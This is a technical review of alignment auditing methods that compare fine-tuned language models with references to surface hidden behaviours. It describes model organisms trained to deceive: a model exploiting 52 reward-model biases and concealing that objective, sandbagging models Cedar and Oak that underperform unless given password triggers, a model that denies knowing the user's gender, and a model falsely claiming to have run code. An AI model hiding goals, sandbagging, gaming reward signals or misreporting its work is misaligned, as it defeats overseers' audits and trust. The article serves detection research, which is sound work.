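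It also worked without the base model, using a model given a safety prompt as the reference instead. Brzozowski and colleagues trace the amplification formula to context-aware decoding, which compares a single model's predictions with and without added text in the prompt. A prompt can therefore create a useful difference without any change in the weights.

The researchers suggest that fine-tuning suppresses safety-related words in a way an auditor can reverse. This fits the training against confession, which teaches a model to avoid certain words but may leave them almost likely enough to appear. The result also means the method need not isolate what fine-tuning changed. With a prompted reference, the logit delta contains whatever the safety prompt changes, and the hidden behaviour has to show up among those changes.

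### Perplexity differencing

The best published result on AuditBench comes from a still simpler comparison. Perplexity differencing, introduced in 2026, looks for text that the tuned model finds natural and another model finds surprising. It has four steps:

1. Take about 10,000 openings of three tokens each from ordinary sources such as web pages or Python code.
2. Have the tuned model continue each opening for up to 100 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token. The opening can stand alone or serve as the start of the assistant's reply to "Tell me anything."
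3. Compute how surprising each continuation is to the tuned model and to a reference model.
4. Sort the continuations by the difference and read the top of the list.

The measure of surprise is perplexity. For a continuation $y$ of $n$ tokens, a model $M$ has perplexity

$$\text{PPL}_M(y) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_M(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big)$$

and the score is $\text{PPL}_{\text{reference}}(y) - \text{PPL}_{\text{tuned}}(y)$. If the tuned model gives each token of a sentence a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives each one 0.05, the perplexities are 2 and 20 and the score is 18. An ordinary sentence might have perplexities of 3 and 4, for a score of 1.

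An agent given the top of this list identified the hidden behaviour in 73% of cases on average, and in nearly all cases for SDF models. If it succeeded in 95% of SDF cases, it must have succeeded in about 51% of TD cases, which is well above the range for rank truncation.

| Method | What it needs besides the tuned model | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | Prompts without chat formatting | 58.0% |
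| Introspection adapter | Hundreds of other fine-tunes of the same base | 59% |
| Rank truncation | The base model's weights | About 60% (from the midpoints of its ranges) |
| Perplexity differencing | A reference model | 73% |

The rows come from studies with different investigators and probably different versions of the KTO models, so gaps of a few points mean little.

The method also worked on most of the other models its developers tried. They tested 76 in all, ranging from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, including sleeper agents and models with planted false facts. If a backdoored model's hidden output was a fixed sentence, that sentence usually came first on the list, even without the trigger. In models with emergent misalignment, the top of the list contained harmful statements on subjects absent from the training data, so the method finds more than memorised text.

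Perplexity differencing always takes the model's most likely next token, so a planted behaviour can appear only if its tokens are the most likely at each step. Unlike logit amplification, the method can't find words with a probability of one in a million, yet it found most of the behaviours. In these models, then, the planted content is the most likely continuation of some arbitrary three-token openings.

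### What an unrelated reference model shows

The developers then replaced the reference with OLMo 3 7B Instruct, which is from another family and a tenth of the size. The agent did nearly as well, and largely the same behaviours became easier to find.

There is no meaningful weight delta between a Llama model and an OLMo model, because their matrices have different shapes and they were trained separately. Their activations don't line up, and their tokenizers differ. For this purpose, the two models share only the ability to score text. The reference therefore cannot isolate what fine-tuning changed. It only filters out sentences to which any competent language model would assign high probability, though this filtering was nearly enough on AuditBench.

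This suggests that leakage explains more of the success than precise knowledge of the delta does. The text completion results support this too, since that tool has no reference model, as does one of the best results on contextual optimism. When the agent had a TD model write the user's side of conversations, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs. Although the TD training had scored only the assistant's messages, the context that triggers the behaviour had leaked into the user messages the model generated.

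This makes AuditBench less informative about reweighting than it first appears. Neither logit amplification nor a method based on leaked text can distinguish old features from new ones. The leaked-text method's success also does not show that small changes are easy to find, because it detects a large side effect of the training.

An unrelated reference model should work less well on subtler changes. For example, OLMo would not give mild flattery a low probability, but a comparison with the model's own base could show that flattery had become more common. OLMo would also give many of Llama's ordinary habits a low probability, and after a gentle fine-tune these might fill the top of the list. The AuditBench models were trained heavily enough on one topic that this evidently was not much of a problem.

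### Do the models leak too much?

The perplexity differencing paper argues that the method's success may point to a flaw in the models used to test auditing tools. A model that was strategically hiding a goal would probably not reveal it when asked to continue three random words. If the test models do reveal their goals this way, the tests will reward tools that detect leakage, and auditors may trust those tools too much. The paper proposes that a model organism meant to represent a hidden behaviour should have to resist perplexity differencing.

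There is independent evidence that tools often detect traces of the training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, removing the average activation delta from a tuned model made it worse at predicting its fine-tuning data but better at predicting unrelated text, as expected if the trace came from overfitting. Kocher and colleagues studied a model fine-tuned on false documents about cakes and Python code, and grouped the words that fine-tuning had made more likely. Besides groups for cakes and code, they found one made up almost entirely of words in capitals, which came from the headings of the synthetic documents.

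Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They point out that AuditBench did not match how strongly its variants showed each behaviour, so a variant could be easier to audit because it misbehaved more. They used seven methods to train three harmless quirks into small models, such as bringing up submarines in military discussions, and adjusted the methods so that each quirk appeared about equally often. How easily auditing tools could find a quirk still varied widely with the training method. But the ranking of the methods changed from one quirk to another, so behaviours trained in with SDF are not always the easiest to find.

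Szablewski and colleagues also passed each quirk on to a second model from a different family by training it on the first model's answers. The second model showed the quirk about as often, but activation oracles identified it in only 16.3% of cases, compared with 41.1% for the models trained directly. The researchers suggest that the second model does not pick up the odd style of the original training data because it learns from another model's ordinary answers. If so, much of what the oracles had been detecting was that style.

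The usual way to make the models more realistic is to mix in unrelated data, but the effect is inconsistent. In eight comparisons by Szablewski and colleagues, it made the quirk harder for activation oracles to find in two cases, easier in two, and made little difference in four. Crude model organisms can also be too hard to audit, which makes a tool look worse than it is rather than better. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reanalysed 19 of the same group's models and found that the logit lens, which translates activations into words, revealed more about a quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge.

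The reply to the leakage argument is that many real audits do not involve a strategically deceptive model. Someone may upload a LoRA adapter with a hidden bias, or a company may fine-tune a model carelessly on narrow data. Such models could leak as much as the AuditBench ones do. Perplexity differencing needs at most about a million generated tokens for one set of openings, and it gives the auditor sentences to follow up. It can also reveal tendencies in ordinary models. In a comparison of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with its base model, many of the top continuations reflected Chinese law and official political positions.

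That seems a fair defence of the method as a low-effort first check, as long as nobody takes a clean result as evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. The method found no sign of the hidden behaviour in two sandbagging models, which deliberately underperform on tests, and almost none in a model that assumes its user is a woman.

### Testing how easily a behaviour comes back

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, try to find behaviours that do not leak. The auditor guesses a behaviour and trains the suspect model to show it openly, but allows only a small share of the parameters to change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should need less training to show it everywhere. The measure is how much of the behaviour appears under this restriction, compared with unrestricted training:

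$$R = \frac{\text{score when training a fraction } p \text{ of the parameters}}{\text{score when training all of them}}$$

The method takes advantage of reweighting, since getting a model to show an existing behaviour in new contexts should change the model less than teaching it that behaviour from scratch.

They tested it on seven of AuditBench's Qwen models, all trained with TD and KTO, the combination that was hardest for the AuditBench agent to audit. The training examples were related to each hidden behaviour but did not exactly match it. When training could change 10 to 20% of the adapter's parameters, these models learned the new behaviour more readily than the untouched Qwen model did.

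This does not yet show that an auditor could use the method on an unknown model. Kane and colleagues chose AuditBench models that clearly showed their behaviours, and they knew what to train for. The untouched Qwen model is also a weak control because it had none of the PRISM-4 training. Another AuditBench model with a different behaviour would be a better control. Kane and colleagues ran that kind of comparison on five simpler models of their own, and in four of them the model's own hidden behaviour came back most fully.

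The method has also worked on a behaviour that nobody deliberately trained in. An earlier automated search had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hasn't, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the adapter's parameters free to change, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims about code and zero for the other two. Safety training may explain part of that gap, since it probably suppresses anger and drug advice more than false claims about code. The result cannot come from the artefacts of a narrow fine-tune, because this model was not built to have a hidden behaviour.

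## A model with 52 hidden biases: many small changes at once

Each AuditBench model has one hidden behaviour. In 2025, Samuel Marks and other researchers at Anthropic built a model with dozens of them, all serving one hidden objective. It puts chocolate in recipes that should not contain any, writes that August has "31.0 days", and gives the atomic number of every chemical element it mentions. It does these things because it has learned that reward models, which score a model's answers during training, give higher scores to answers that include them. An auditor who compares this model with its base has to find many small changes, most of which affect only answers on a particular subject.

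### The auditing game

Marks and his colleagues invented 52 biases for reward models and trained a version of Claude on synthetic documents describing them. Further training taught the model to exploit the biases and to hide that it was doing so. According to one of the 52, reward models give very low scores to answers admitting that flawed training may have affected a model's behaviour, which gave the model a reason to hide what it was doing. The project took several months, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*.

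Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had its weights and samples of its training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only prompt the model through an API, did not. Marks told VentureBeat that audits like these take human teams a few days.

The concealment training had covered what the model said as the assistant, so when investigators made it write the user's next message instead, it sometimes revealed its objective (in 1.2% of samples). Asking it to complete a third-person description of an assistant behaving strangely worked better, at 11.4%. Investigators also found SAE latents that were active when the model was considering its objective, even on innocent questions. The training data seems to have mattered most. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, concludes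 that success relied heavily on the data samples. Neither account mentions any team comparing the model with its base.

The winning teams had both weights and data and the losing team had neither, so it is hard to tell how much each kind of access contributed. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* offers partial evidence from AI agents that played the same game using chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data. A single agent won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early ideas. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. These rates may be somewhat too high, since Anthropic also used this game while developing the agents.

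### An open copy

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) taught the same biases to Llama 3.3 70B Instruct so that other researchers would have a model to test (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). They first trained it on the original documents. They then sampled several answers to each of many ordinary prompts and had a language model count the biases that each answer exploited. Using DPO, they trained Llama towards the two highest-scoring answers and away from the two lowest. Finally, they used DPO again to teach it to conceal its objective from a hostile questioner.

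The researchers left five biases out of the middle stage, so the model knew these only from the documents. It learned to exploit them anyway, which suggests that it had learned a general rule of acting on whatever it had read about reward models. A harder test gave weaker evidence for this. The researchers gave the model news articles, one of which revealed a new preference, and attributed the preference either to a reward model or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. Llama followed the preference only slightly more often when it was attributed to a reward model. In the original Claude model, the same gap had grown by 11 percentage points over training. The copy may therefore be closer to a model with many separate biases than to one with a single objective.

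The concealment worked better in the copy than in the original. Confessions fell to nearly zero, even when the questioner knew the secret or could write the opening words of the model's answer. Making the model write the user's messages or complete a third-person description no longer revealed the secret either.

An SAE trained on ordinary Llama activations, and not on the documents, still had a latent that fires where the model exploits a bias. Sheshadri and colleagues found this latent, number 30277, among the 20 with the highest total activation on the token that marks the assistant's turn. It fires on exploited biases such as a country's population in brackets, an unnecessary decimal place, a film recommendation or a reminder to vote, and also on the documents that describe the biases. In the original Llama model, it fires mainly on chemistry and technology, and sometimes on text about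 machine learning.

This looks like an old feature that fine-tuning has put to use in new contexts. However, the researchers examined the original model on ordinary chats, not on the biased answers. If the latent also fires when the original model reads those answers, then it responds to that kind of text, and fine-tuning has changed only how often the model writes it. It is also unclear whether the latent would have helped an auditor who did not know the biases. They would see a latent for chemistry and technology firing on a reminder to vote, and might well attribute it to a messy dictionary.

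### Counting the words that fine-tuning raised

Kocher and colleagues applied Diff Mining, their output comparison, to the Llama copy. In the setup they recommend, both models read the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web pages, which gives 30,000 positions. At each position $x$, the auditor computes the logit deltas $\Delta(x)$ of all the tokens in the vocabulary and keeps the 100 tokens with the largest. The score of a token $v$ is the number of positions at which it made the list:

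$$s(v) = \sum_x \mathbb{1}\big[v \in \text{top}_{100}\,\Delta(x)\big]$$

The result is the set of tokens with the highest counts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, random lists would include each token at 0.1% of positions. In the 52-bias model, " chocolate" appeared at 12.5%.

Averaging the logit deltas gave noisy results or none. Counting also works as well with log-probabilities as with logits. It uses only the order of the deltas at each position, and converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same number from every token at that position. A provider that returns only the five most likely tokens is harder to work with, because the two models' lists may have few tokens in common.

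In the Llama copy, Kocher and colleagues found tokens related to at least a third of the biases. The table gives some examples.

| Text the models read | Token | Share of positions | Related bias of the invented reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | "AI" | 60.6% | The subject of all 52 |
| Web pages | " Kotlin" | 14.9% | They penalise nullable types in Kotlin, a programming language |
| Web pages | " chocolate" | 12.5% | They prefer recipes with chocolate |
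| Web pages | " atomic" | 11.5% | They like the atomic number after each element |
| Web pages | " Hindi" | 7.7% | They penalise English loanwords in Hindi |
| Text in several languages | " color" | 16.8% | They prefer Spanish answers that contain a colour word |
| School mathematics problems | " odds" | 14.5% | They like probabilities written as odds |

Neither colours nor odds appeared among the 52 top tokens on web pages. A habit that applies only to Spanish answers may barely affect the logits on an English page, so the choice of text matters here as it does for activation comparisons. The auditor can bring out more of these habits without guessing them first, by running the method on a few varied collections of text.

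The colour bias is one of the five that the middle stage of training left out. The training documents described it, but Sheshadri and colleagues tried to filter out every preference example where it could apply. The documents alone can therefore probably put its tokens at the top of the list. The learning rate was also 40 times higher in the document stage than in either DPO stage, so the documents probably account for most of the change in the weights. An auditor should therefore treat these tokens as signs of subjects that came up in training, and test separately whether they affect the model's behaviour. Running Diff Mining on a copy that had been through only the document stage would help show how much the later training adds.

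### From a word to a bias

Kocher and colleagues matched tokens to a known list of biases, but an auditor would have only the tokens, some of which are much more helpful than others. The tokens " atomic", " aluminum", " iron", " silicon" and " sodium" together suggest a habit involving chemical elements, and asking the model about aluminium would soon reveal that it adds the atomic number in brackets. " Kotlin" is less helpful because the bias is against using nullable types, and an auditor reading a page of Kotlin code is unlikely to notice that an optional feature is missing. " math" relates to a habit of reassuring users that mathematics can be difficult, which an auditor checking the model's arithmetic would not be looking for.

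The counts don't separate useful tokens from useless ones either, so an auditor has to judge which are meaningful. " Hindi" and " population" each appear at 7.7% of positions, as does " for". Several bare digits rank above " iron", and so does "XYZ", which Kocher and colleagues do not link to any bias.

The shared objective is harder to find than the individual biases. Kocher and colleagues point out that "AI" in various spellings dominates the list, which reflects the common theme. But neither "reward" nor "bias" is among the 52 top tokens on web pages, and a model trained on harmless articles about AI would presumably also have "AI" at the top. An auditor would have to infer a lot to get from "this model was trained on something about AI, chocolate and Kotlin" to "this model tries to please reward models". In tests on simpler models, an AI agent identified the fine-tuning better when it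 had the list of tokens. Kocher and colleagues report no such test on the 52-bias model, so nobody knows how many of its biases an auditor with this list would identify correctly.

Still, the list survived training that had defeated every attempt to make the model reveal its biases. Diff Mining had similar success with a model trained to play a guessing game without ever outputting its secret word, "smile". The top tokens Diff Mining found included " selfies" and " photos". Training a model not to output something evidently does not stop related words from becoming more likely in unrelated text.

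### Sorting the words into topics

A single list mixes all the biases together. Diff Mining can also sort the tokens into topics, using non-negative matrix factorisation. It builds a matrix $M$ with a row for each position and a column for each token, fills in the largest positive logit deltas, and sets everything else to zero. It then looks for two smaller matrices, also without negative entries, whose product is close to $M$:

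$$M \approx WH$$

Each row of $H$ is a topic, given as a weight on every token, and each row of $W$ gives the strength of every topic at one position. Suppose that fine-tuning raises " chocolate" and " cocoa" on pages about food, and " Kotlin" and " Scala" on pages about software. Two topics can then reproduce the whole matrix, and the method will separate food from software without any information about what the words mean. This separation works only if the changes show up in different places. If all four words rose together everywhere, one topic would fit as well as two.

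Kocher and colleagues demonstrate this on the model with false beliefs about cakes and Python code. They asked for five topics and got one for each subject. The other three reflected formatting: the capitalised headings mentioned earlier, a topic made up mostly of word endings, and one of miscellaneous words with the same pattern of spaces and capitals. The paper shows no such result for the 52-bias model, where an auditor would have to choose many more topics without knowing how many biases there are. Groups like the chemical elements might separate well, but a bias represented by a single token would be easy to miss among the word endings.

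### Rank truncation with many directions

Rank truncation keeps only the strongest part of each matrix's weight delta. Its developers also tried it on an adapter with these 52 biases, presumably the public Llama one. They questioned the truncated model much as they had questioned the AuditBench models, and an AI investigator made ten guesses from the answers, so it could name at most ten of the biases.

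| Directions kept per matrix | Biases found | Mentions of reward models in the answers | Did the investigator bring up reward models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | No |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | Yes |

Truncation to one direction found 85 to 98% of the behaviours in AuditBench models trained on documents. The 52-bias model also learned from documents, and it readily described its objective before the concealment training. If self-knowledge were enough for truncation to work, it should have worked here too. Its failure on this model supports the other explanation, that truncation works when one direction dominates the delta. The developers found that this adapter's matrices have much higher stable ranks than those of the AuditBench models.

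In an idealised case where each of the 52 biases had its own direction in a matrix and all were equally strong, the stable rank would be 52. The top direction would hold about 2% of the energy and the top three about 6%. The real biases probably overlap, since two directions per matrix were enough to find three of them. However, the investigator mentioned their common subject, reward models, only when three directions were kept, though one might have expected it to be the strongest thing in the delta, as "AI" is in the outputs.

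The auditor could keep more directions. The public adapter is the sum of three adapters of rank 256, one for each stage of training, so each matrix can have up to 768. Keeping all of them restores the original model, including its concealment. An intermediate number may restore most of the biases and little of the concealment, but the developers stopped at three and describe the experiment as preliminary. An auditor could try several numbers and compare the answers, which takes little extra work once the singular vectors are available.

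### Diluting the training data

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* compares activations using a method called the Activation Difference Lens. The method averages the activation differences on random text, translates that average into words, and also steers the tuned model with it to see what the model writes. The average is one vector per token position, so the method works best when fine-tuning has shifted activations in the same direction on nearly every text.

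Such a push can still be detectable among many other changes. When the researchers compared narrowly trained chat models with the pretrained models they were made from, the delta also included all of the chat training, but their AI agent identified the narrow training about as well as before. Mixing ordinary text into the narrow training itself makes identification much harder, because the model can no longer reduce its error by bringing up the topic everywhere. With equal amounts of ordinary text and fine-tuning documents, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5, the score for identifying the right topic without details.

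Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens on versions of Qwen3 1.7B trained on false baking facts, with zero to two ordinary texts added per document. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens and an agent using them scored higher, including in settings where the Activation Difference Lens had failed. The researchers attribute the advantage to words whose logits have risen but which remain too unlikely to appear in generated text. In one of these baking models, the logit of "cake" rose at 29,862 of 30,000 positions, by 2.94 on average.

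A large number of biases should hurt the Activation Difference Lens much as dilution does, though neither group tested it on the 52-bias model. If each bias shifts the average activation by the same amount, in a direction perpendicular to all the others, the combined shift has a cosine similarity of only 0.14 ($1/\sqrt{52}$) with any one of them. Translating that shift into words would probably give an unclear result, or just the subject the biases share. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* likewise expects training on diverse data with several objectives to leave weaker and more scattered signals. Diff Mining has room for more biases because it lists 100 tokens at every position, so it can count " chocolate" even if " Kotlin" or "AI" ranks higher.

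Dilution may weaken these methods partly because the model learns less. In Llama 3.2 1B, adding one ordinary text for every ten documents removed the readable trace, but the model also learned the false facts less firmly. The Qwen and Gemma models retained more of the false facts as their traces faded.

Dilution can also add misleading signals. In many of the diluted models, Diff Mining showed that pornographic words had become more likely. Kocher and colleagues suggest that the ordinary web text contained such language, or that training on this text undid some of the earlier training that had suppressed it. If a model's only planted fault was bad baking advice, an auditor who saw those words at the top of the list could easily waste time looking for a hidden sexual behaviour.

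## User-gender and sandbagging models: real differences that are not the hidden one

Comparing two models can reveal real differences and still miss the planted behaviour. This happened with a model that assumes its user is a woman, and with sandbagging models, which deliberately do badly on tests. In both cases, fine-tuning had also changed the models in ways that were much easier to notice.

### A model that assumes its user is a woman

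In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the chat model Gemma 2 9B on 500 questions whose answers depend on the user's gender. The answers always suited a woman, but the data never stated the user's gender. Further examples taught the model to deny knowing the gender. To weaken the traces that narrow training leaves in activations, the researchers mixed in ten unrelated conversations from Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions and answers, for every gendered one.

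The training worked, since the tuned model did about as well on two-choice questions whose right answer depended on gender as the original Gemma did when the prompt stated the gender. An SAE trained before this fine-tuning helped an AI auditor guess the gender from the tuned model's activations, but not from the original model's. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have made Gemma use gender features it already had, even for users who hadn't stated their gender.

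In 2026, Google DeepMind tried to find this behaviour with "diffing agents". A diffing agent writes its own prompts, gets up to five answers to each from both models, and has ten turns to find and confirm a difference. The researchers ran the agent 50 times, each with a different opening prompt. It reported that the tuned model wrote short single paragraphs where Gemma wrote long, structured answers. It also reported that the tuned model dropped code formatting even when asked to use it, and no longer mentioned being an AI when a user needed help with something dangerous. Several of these findings held up when the researchers checked them, but none concerned gender.

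*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two other methods on the same model. Both start from the two models' answers to 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. In the LLM-based method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, then summarises each group of similar differences. In the SAE-based method, Llama 3.3 70B reads all the answers, and the method identifies which SAE latents fire more often on one model's text than on the other's. This method still compares outputs, because the SAE never receives the activations of the two models being compared.

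Both methods reported that the tuned model gave shorter, less detailed answers and sometimes repeated itself. The LLM-based method also found that the model made up facts more often. Neither method detected the assumption about gender.

Perplexity differencing did little better. None of its top 100 completions clearly showed the behaviour, and only a few of the top 200 did.

### Why the assumption stayed hidden

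Kempf and colleagues investigated why they had missed the tuned model's assumption that the user is female. They confirmed that the model makes this assumption when someone asks what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of their 1,000 prompts were likely to bring it out. They sampled 200 answers to each of these 57 prompts from both models, and fewer than 7% assumed a female user. At that rate, about four of the original 1,000 answers would have shown the behaviour. Even those four would not have distinguished the models, because the original Gemma made the assumption about as often as the tuned model. A larger test with 513 suitable prompts gave the same result.

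The AI judges were also unreliable on this question. Two answers about packing for Morocco advised modest clothing "especially for women", but one judge decided that only the first assumed a female user.

A rare behaviour can still be found if it is distinctive. In the same study, both methods detected a Qwen model that had learned to give risky financial advice, although the judge identified harmful advice on only 3.4% of new prompts. The base model never gave the more harmful answer on those prompts, so the difference was clear whenever it appeared.

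In the gender model, the judge noticed a difference in length, a side effect of the tuning, on 83% of new prompts, and the tuned model's answer was the shorter one 97% of the time. The Alpaca data probably caused this, since its answers tend to be short and plain, though neither group tested it. If so, the data meant to make the model a fairer test also introduced another difference for auditors to find.

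Google DeepMind's agent could write its own prompts, so it could have asked about wedding clothes. One of its opening prompts even asked for jokes about the user's outfit. But it had instructions to stop once it had confirmed one difference. If the first few answers show that one model writes a paragraph and the other writes a page, the agent can report that difference and has little reason to continue. All 50 runs could end this way. An easy improvement to try is telling later runs what earlier ones found.

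The secret is easy to extract for someone who knows what to ask about. When Cywiński and colleagues made the model continue an answer that began as if to reveal its secret, their auditor guessed the user's gender correctly more than 90% of the time. That auditor already knew the secret was the user's gender, so random guessing would have been right half the time.

### Google DeepMind's defence and its controls

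Google DeepMind argues that this was a failure of the model organism rather than the agent, because the agent's job was to find behavioural differences and it found some. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning slightly damages many model organisms, so that the intended behaviour is only one of several changes and often not the most noticeable.

Their controls support part of this argument. When both models were identical, the agent seldom reported a difference. The researchers then gave one of two identical copies of a model a hidden instruction, such as to answer in French, but only when the prompt met some condition, such as being under 30 words long. The agent often worked out the behaviour, and sometimes the exact condition. In one run, it reported that the model answered in French to prompts of up to about 175 characters and in English to those over about 180.

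The agent was worse at finding the conditions that trigger behaviours than at finding the behaviours themselves. One model used British spelling only when the prompt contained a spelling mistake, and none of the 50 opening prompts contained one. The agent instead reported that the two copies answered "Are you Gemini?" differently. That question has no spelling mistake, so this was probably a false alarm.

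The third control tested whether the second model was needed. The researchers planted subtler changes, such as answers about 10% longer or a different indentation in Python code, and compared the diffing agent with an auditor that could question only the changed model. The diffing agent almost always did better. With the indentation change, it found that one model used four spaces and the other two, while the single-model auditor reported that nearly every dog and cat in the model's stories was called Barnaby. That may well be true, but the unchanged model presumably did the same, so comparing the two would have shown that it wasn't a difference.

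These controls show that the agent can find a planted difference when almost nothing else differs. Real fine-tuning usually changes length, tone and formatting too, and an auditor has to work with whatever model the developer supplies, so the gender model is quite a realistic test in that respect. The better argument for Google DeepMind's view is that, as Kempf and colleagues found, the behaviour hardly appears on ordinary prompts, so output comparisons had very little to detect.

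Cywiński and colleagues also trained a version that assumes its user is a man, and comparing the two versions might have worked. The comparison should cancel out the short answers and lost formatting, leaving gender as the main difference. None of the three attempts did this. An outside auditor would rarely have a second version like this, but a developer could train one.

### The sandbagging game

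*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game organised by the UK AI Security Institute in which one team built five models and another had to work out which were sandbagging.

The two sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, were both made from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Cedar imitates the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B unless the prompt begins with a password of three meaningless tokens. It scores 75% on a set of reasoning problems without the password and 90% with it. Cedar was trained to match the small model's full next-token probabilities, so it makes the kind of mistakes that a weaker model makes. Oak underperforms only on hacking exercises, often by sending commands to its tools in the wrong format. Its password is a list of tools indented by two spaces instead of the usual four.

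The other three models were harmless decoys, two of which had odd habits meant to mislead the auditors. The auditors estimated how likely each model was to be sandbagging, first without being allowed to train the models and then with training.

| Model | What it really was | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking; overused double negatives | 93% | 49% |
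| Baobab | Harmless; overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless; sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless; Llama 3.1 8B with 300 layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

They classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. (The scoring rules rewarded extreme answers, so the auditors were probably less sure than these figures suggest.)

In the first phase, the auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different system prompts and using deception probes, which are trained to tell honest from dishonest statements. Changing the prompt often improved the harmless models' performance as much as the sandbaggers'. The probes correctly pointed to Cedar, but double negatives triggered them in Baobab and Oak, and the auditors did not trust them enough to rely on them.

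### Comparisons with the right and wrong model

The rules did not let the auditors identify the original models or compare the five suspects with one another. The only outside model they could compare against was Llama 3.1 8B, which they knew to be harmless. Cedar had learned to imitate that model, so its mistakes looked normal by comparison, and after the first phase the auditors named Cedar as the only model fit for release. Yew was Llama 3.1 8B with enough extra layers to look like a 73-billion-parameter model. The auditors expected a model of that size to do better and concluded that it was sandbagging.

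After the game, Taylor and colleagues compared the sandbaggers Cedar and Oak with the original Llama 3.3 70B, using an SAE trained on the original. On harmless chat requests, latents for programming errors, hedging or refusal ranked among the most active in the sandbaggers but not in the original, which could have made an auditor suspicious. But a latent for Indonesian and Malay grammar also ranked high in both sandbaggers, for no obvious reason. On the test questions, the original model's top latent was about refusing unethical requests, although the model had refused nothing. The SAE did not fit the decoys, which came from other models, so it is unclear how many false alarms this method would have raised.

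An auditor with the original model could also compare test scores. On the hacking exercises, Llama 3.3 70B scored 56%, Oak 28% and Cedar 31%. But ordinary fine-tuning can lower scores too. Baobab and Maple each lost 11 points on the same exercises, and the organisers excluded those results because they could not rule out sandbagging. Oak's largest drop was at noughts and crosses, from 100% to 37%, and its password raised the score only to 39%. Timeouts made this test unreliable for Oak, but an auditor who started with the largest drop would have investigated the wrong task.

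Perplexity differencing missed the sandbagging in both models but found the double negatives in one of them, presumably Oak. Of Oak's roughly 79,000 training examples, about 21,000 taught it to fail and only 1,000 taught its odd habits. How much a model was trained on a behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how visible that behaviour will be. Unlike double negatives, which can appear in almost any text, failure on hacking exercises can appear only when the model is given one.

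### One correct example

The best intervention was to train each model on a single correct solution to a test problem, written by a stronger model. This raised Cedar's score on the reasoning problems from 75% to 92%, slightly above its score with the password, and convinced the auditors that Cedar was sandbagging. The auditors ran out of time to try it on the hacking exercises. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose from 28% to 64%, above the 41% it scored with its password.

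Training on one example worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Baobab, which was not sandbagging, gained 10 points on difficult science questions. It also went from 28% to 98% at noughts and crosses, where the opponent always plays the same way and the model could copy the winning moves. A large improvement therefore does not prove that a model was sandbagging. The effect carried over between tasks only when the sandbagging was broad. Training Cedar on one science question raised its hacking score by 17 points, but training Oak on other tasks did not improve its hacking score.

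Sandbagging of this kind is a clear case of reweighting. A password of three meaningless tokens cannot teach a model to reason, so Cedar must have kept its ability to reason and changed when it uses it. Similarly, the small models that Jain and colleagues studied could still count one letter after learning to report the count of another. Cedar did have to learn which mistakes a smaller model makes, but this may also draw on older features. The deception probes, trained on the model's responses to instructions to be honest or dishonest, gave higher scores when Cedar was sandbagging than when it had the password. But at noughts and crosses, they often gave higher scores when Cedar played well.

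A sandbagging model still has the ability it isn't using, so very little training restores it. This also makes sandbagging hard to find by comparing outputs, because an auditor would have to notice that the ability is there but unused. The wrong answer is different for every question, so no particular word or sentence becomes more common, and methods that look for unusual text have little to find.

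### Which differences to check first

Most comparisons produce a list of true differences, and the auditor has to decide which ones matter. The obvious way is to rank them by size. Earlier work used a score that Kempf and colleagues show is equivalent to

$$f\,(2a - 1)$$

where $f$ is the share of prompts on which the judge sees the difference and $a$ is how often it then points to the expected model. For the Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, shorter answers score 0.73 and harmful advice scores 0.034. An auditor who ranked by this score would put a change of style far above the fault that matters.

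Kempf and colleagues also had three AI models rate from 1 to 5 how interesting each difference would be if true. Shorter answers in the Qwen model then fell to 1.67, but harmful advice still received only 2.67, less than the 3.33 for made-up facts. The same harmful advice scored 4.33 when the SAE-based method's description added that the model presented it as a simple or overconfident solution. Because the ratings are this sensitive to wording, an auditor should not discard a difference because of one low score. The AI filter that Jiralerspong and Bricken use on crosscoder latents likewise errs towards flagging too many.

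Rating by content does help in one way with the gender model. The model's tendency to make up facts was rated highest of its published differences, at 4.0. Nobody planted this tendency, so an auditor would score nothing for finding it in an auditing game, but anyone thinking of releasing the model would want to know about it.

To check for sandbagging, an auditor could rank lost abilities by how much harm they could do and then test whether one correct example restores them. Hacking would rank well above noughts and crosses, even though Oak's score fell much further at the game. The auditor would also need a harmless model with similar fine-tuning, to see how much one example normally improves performance.
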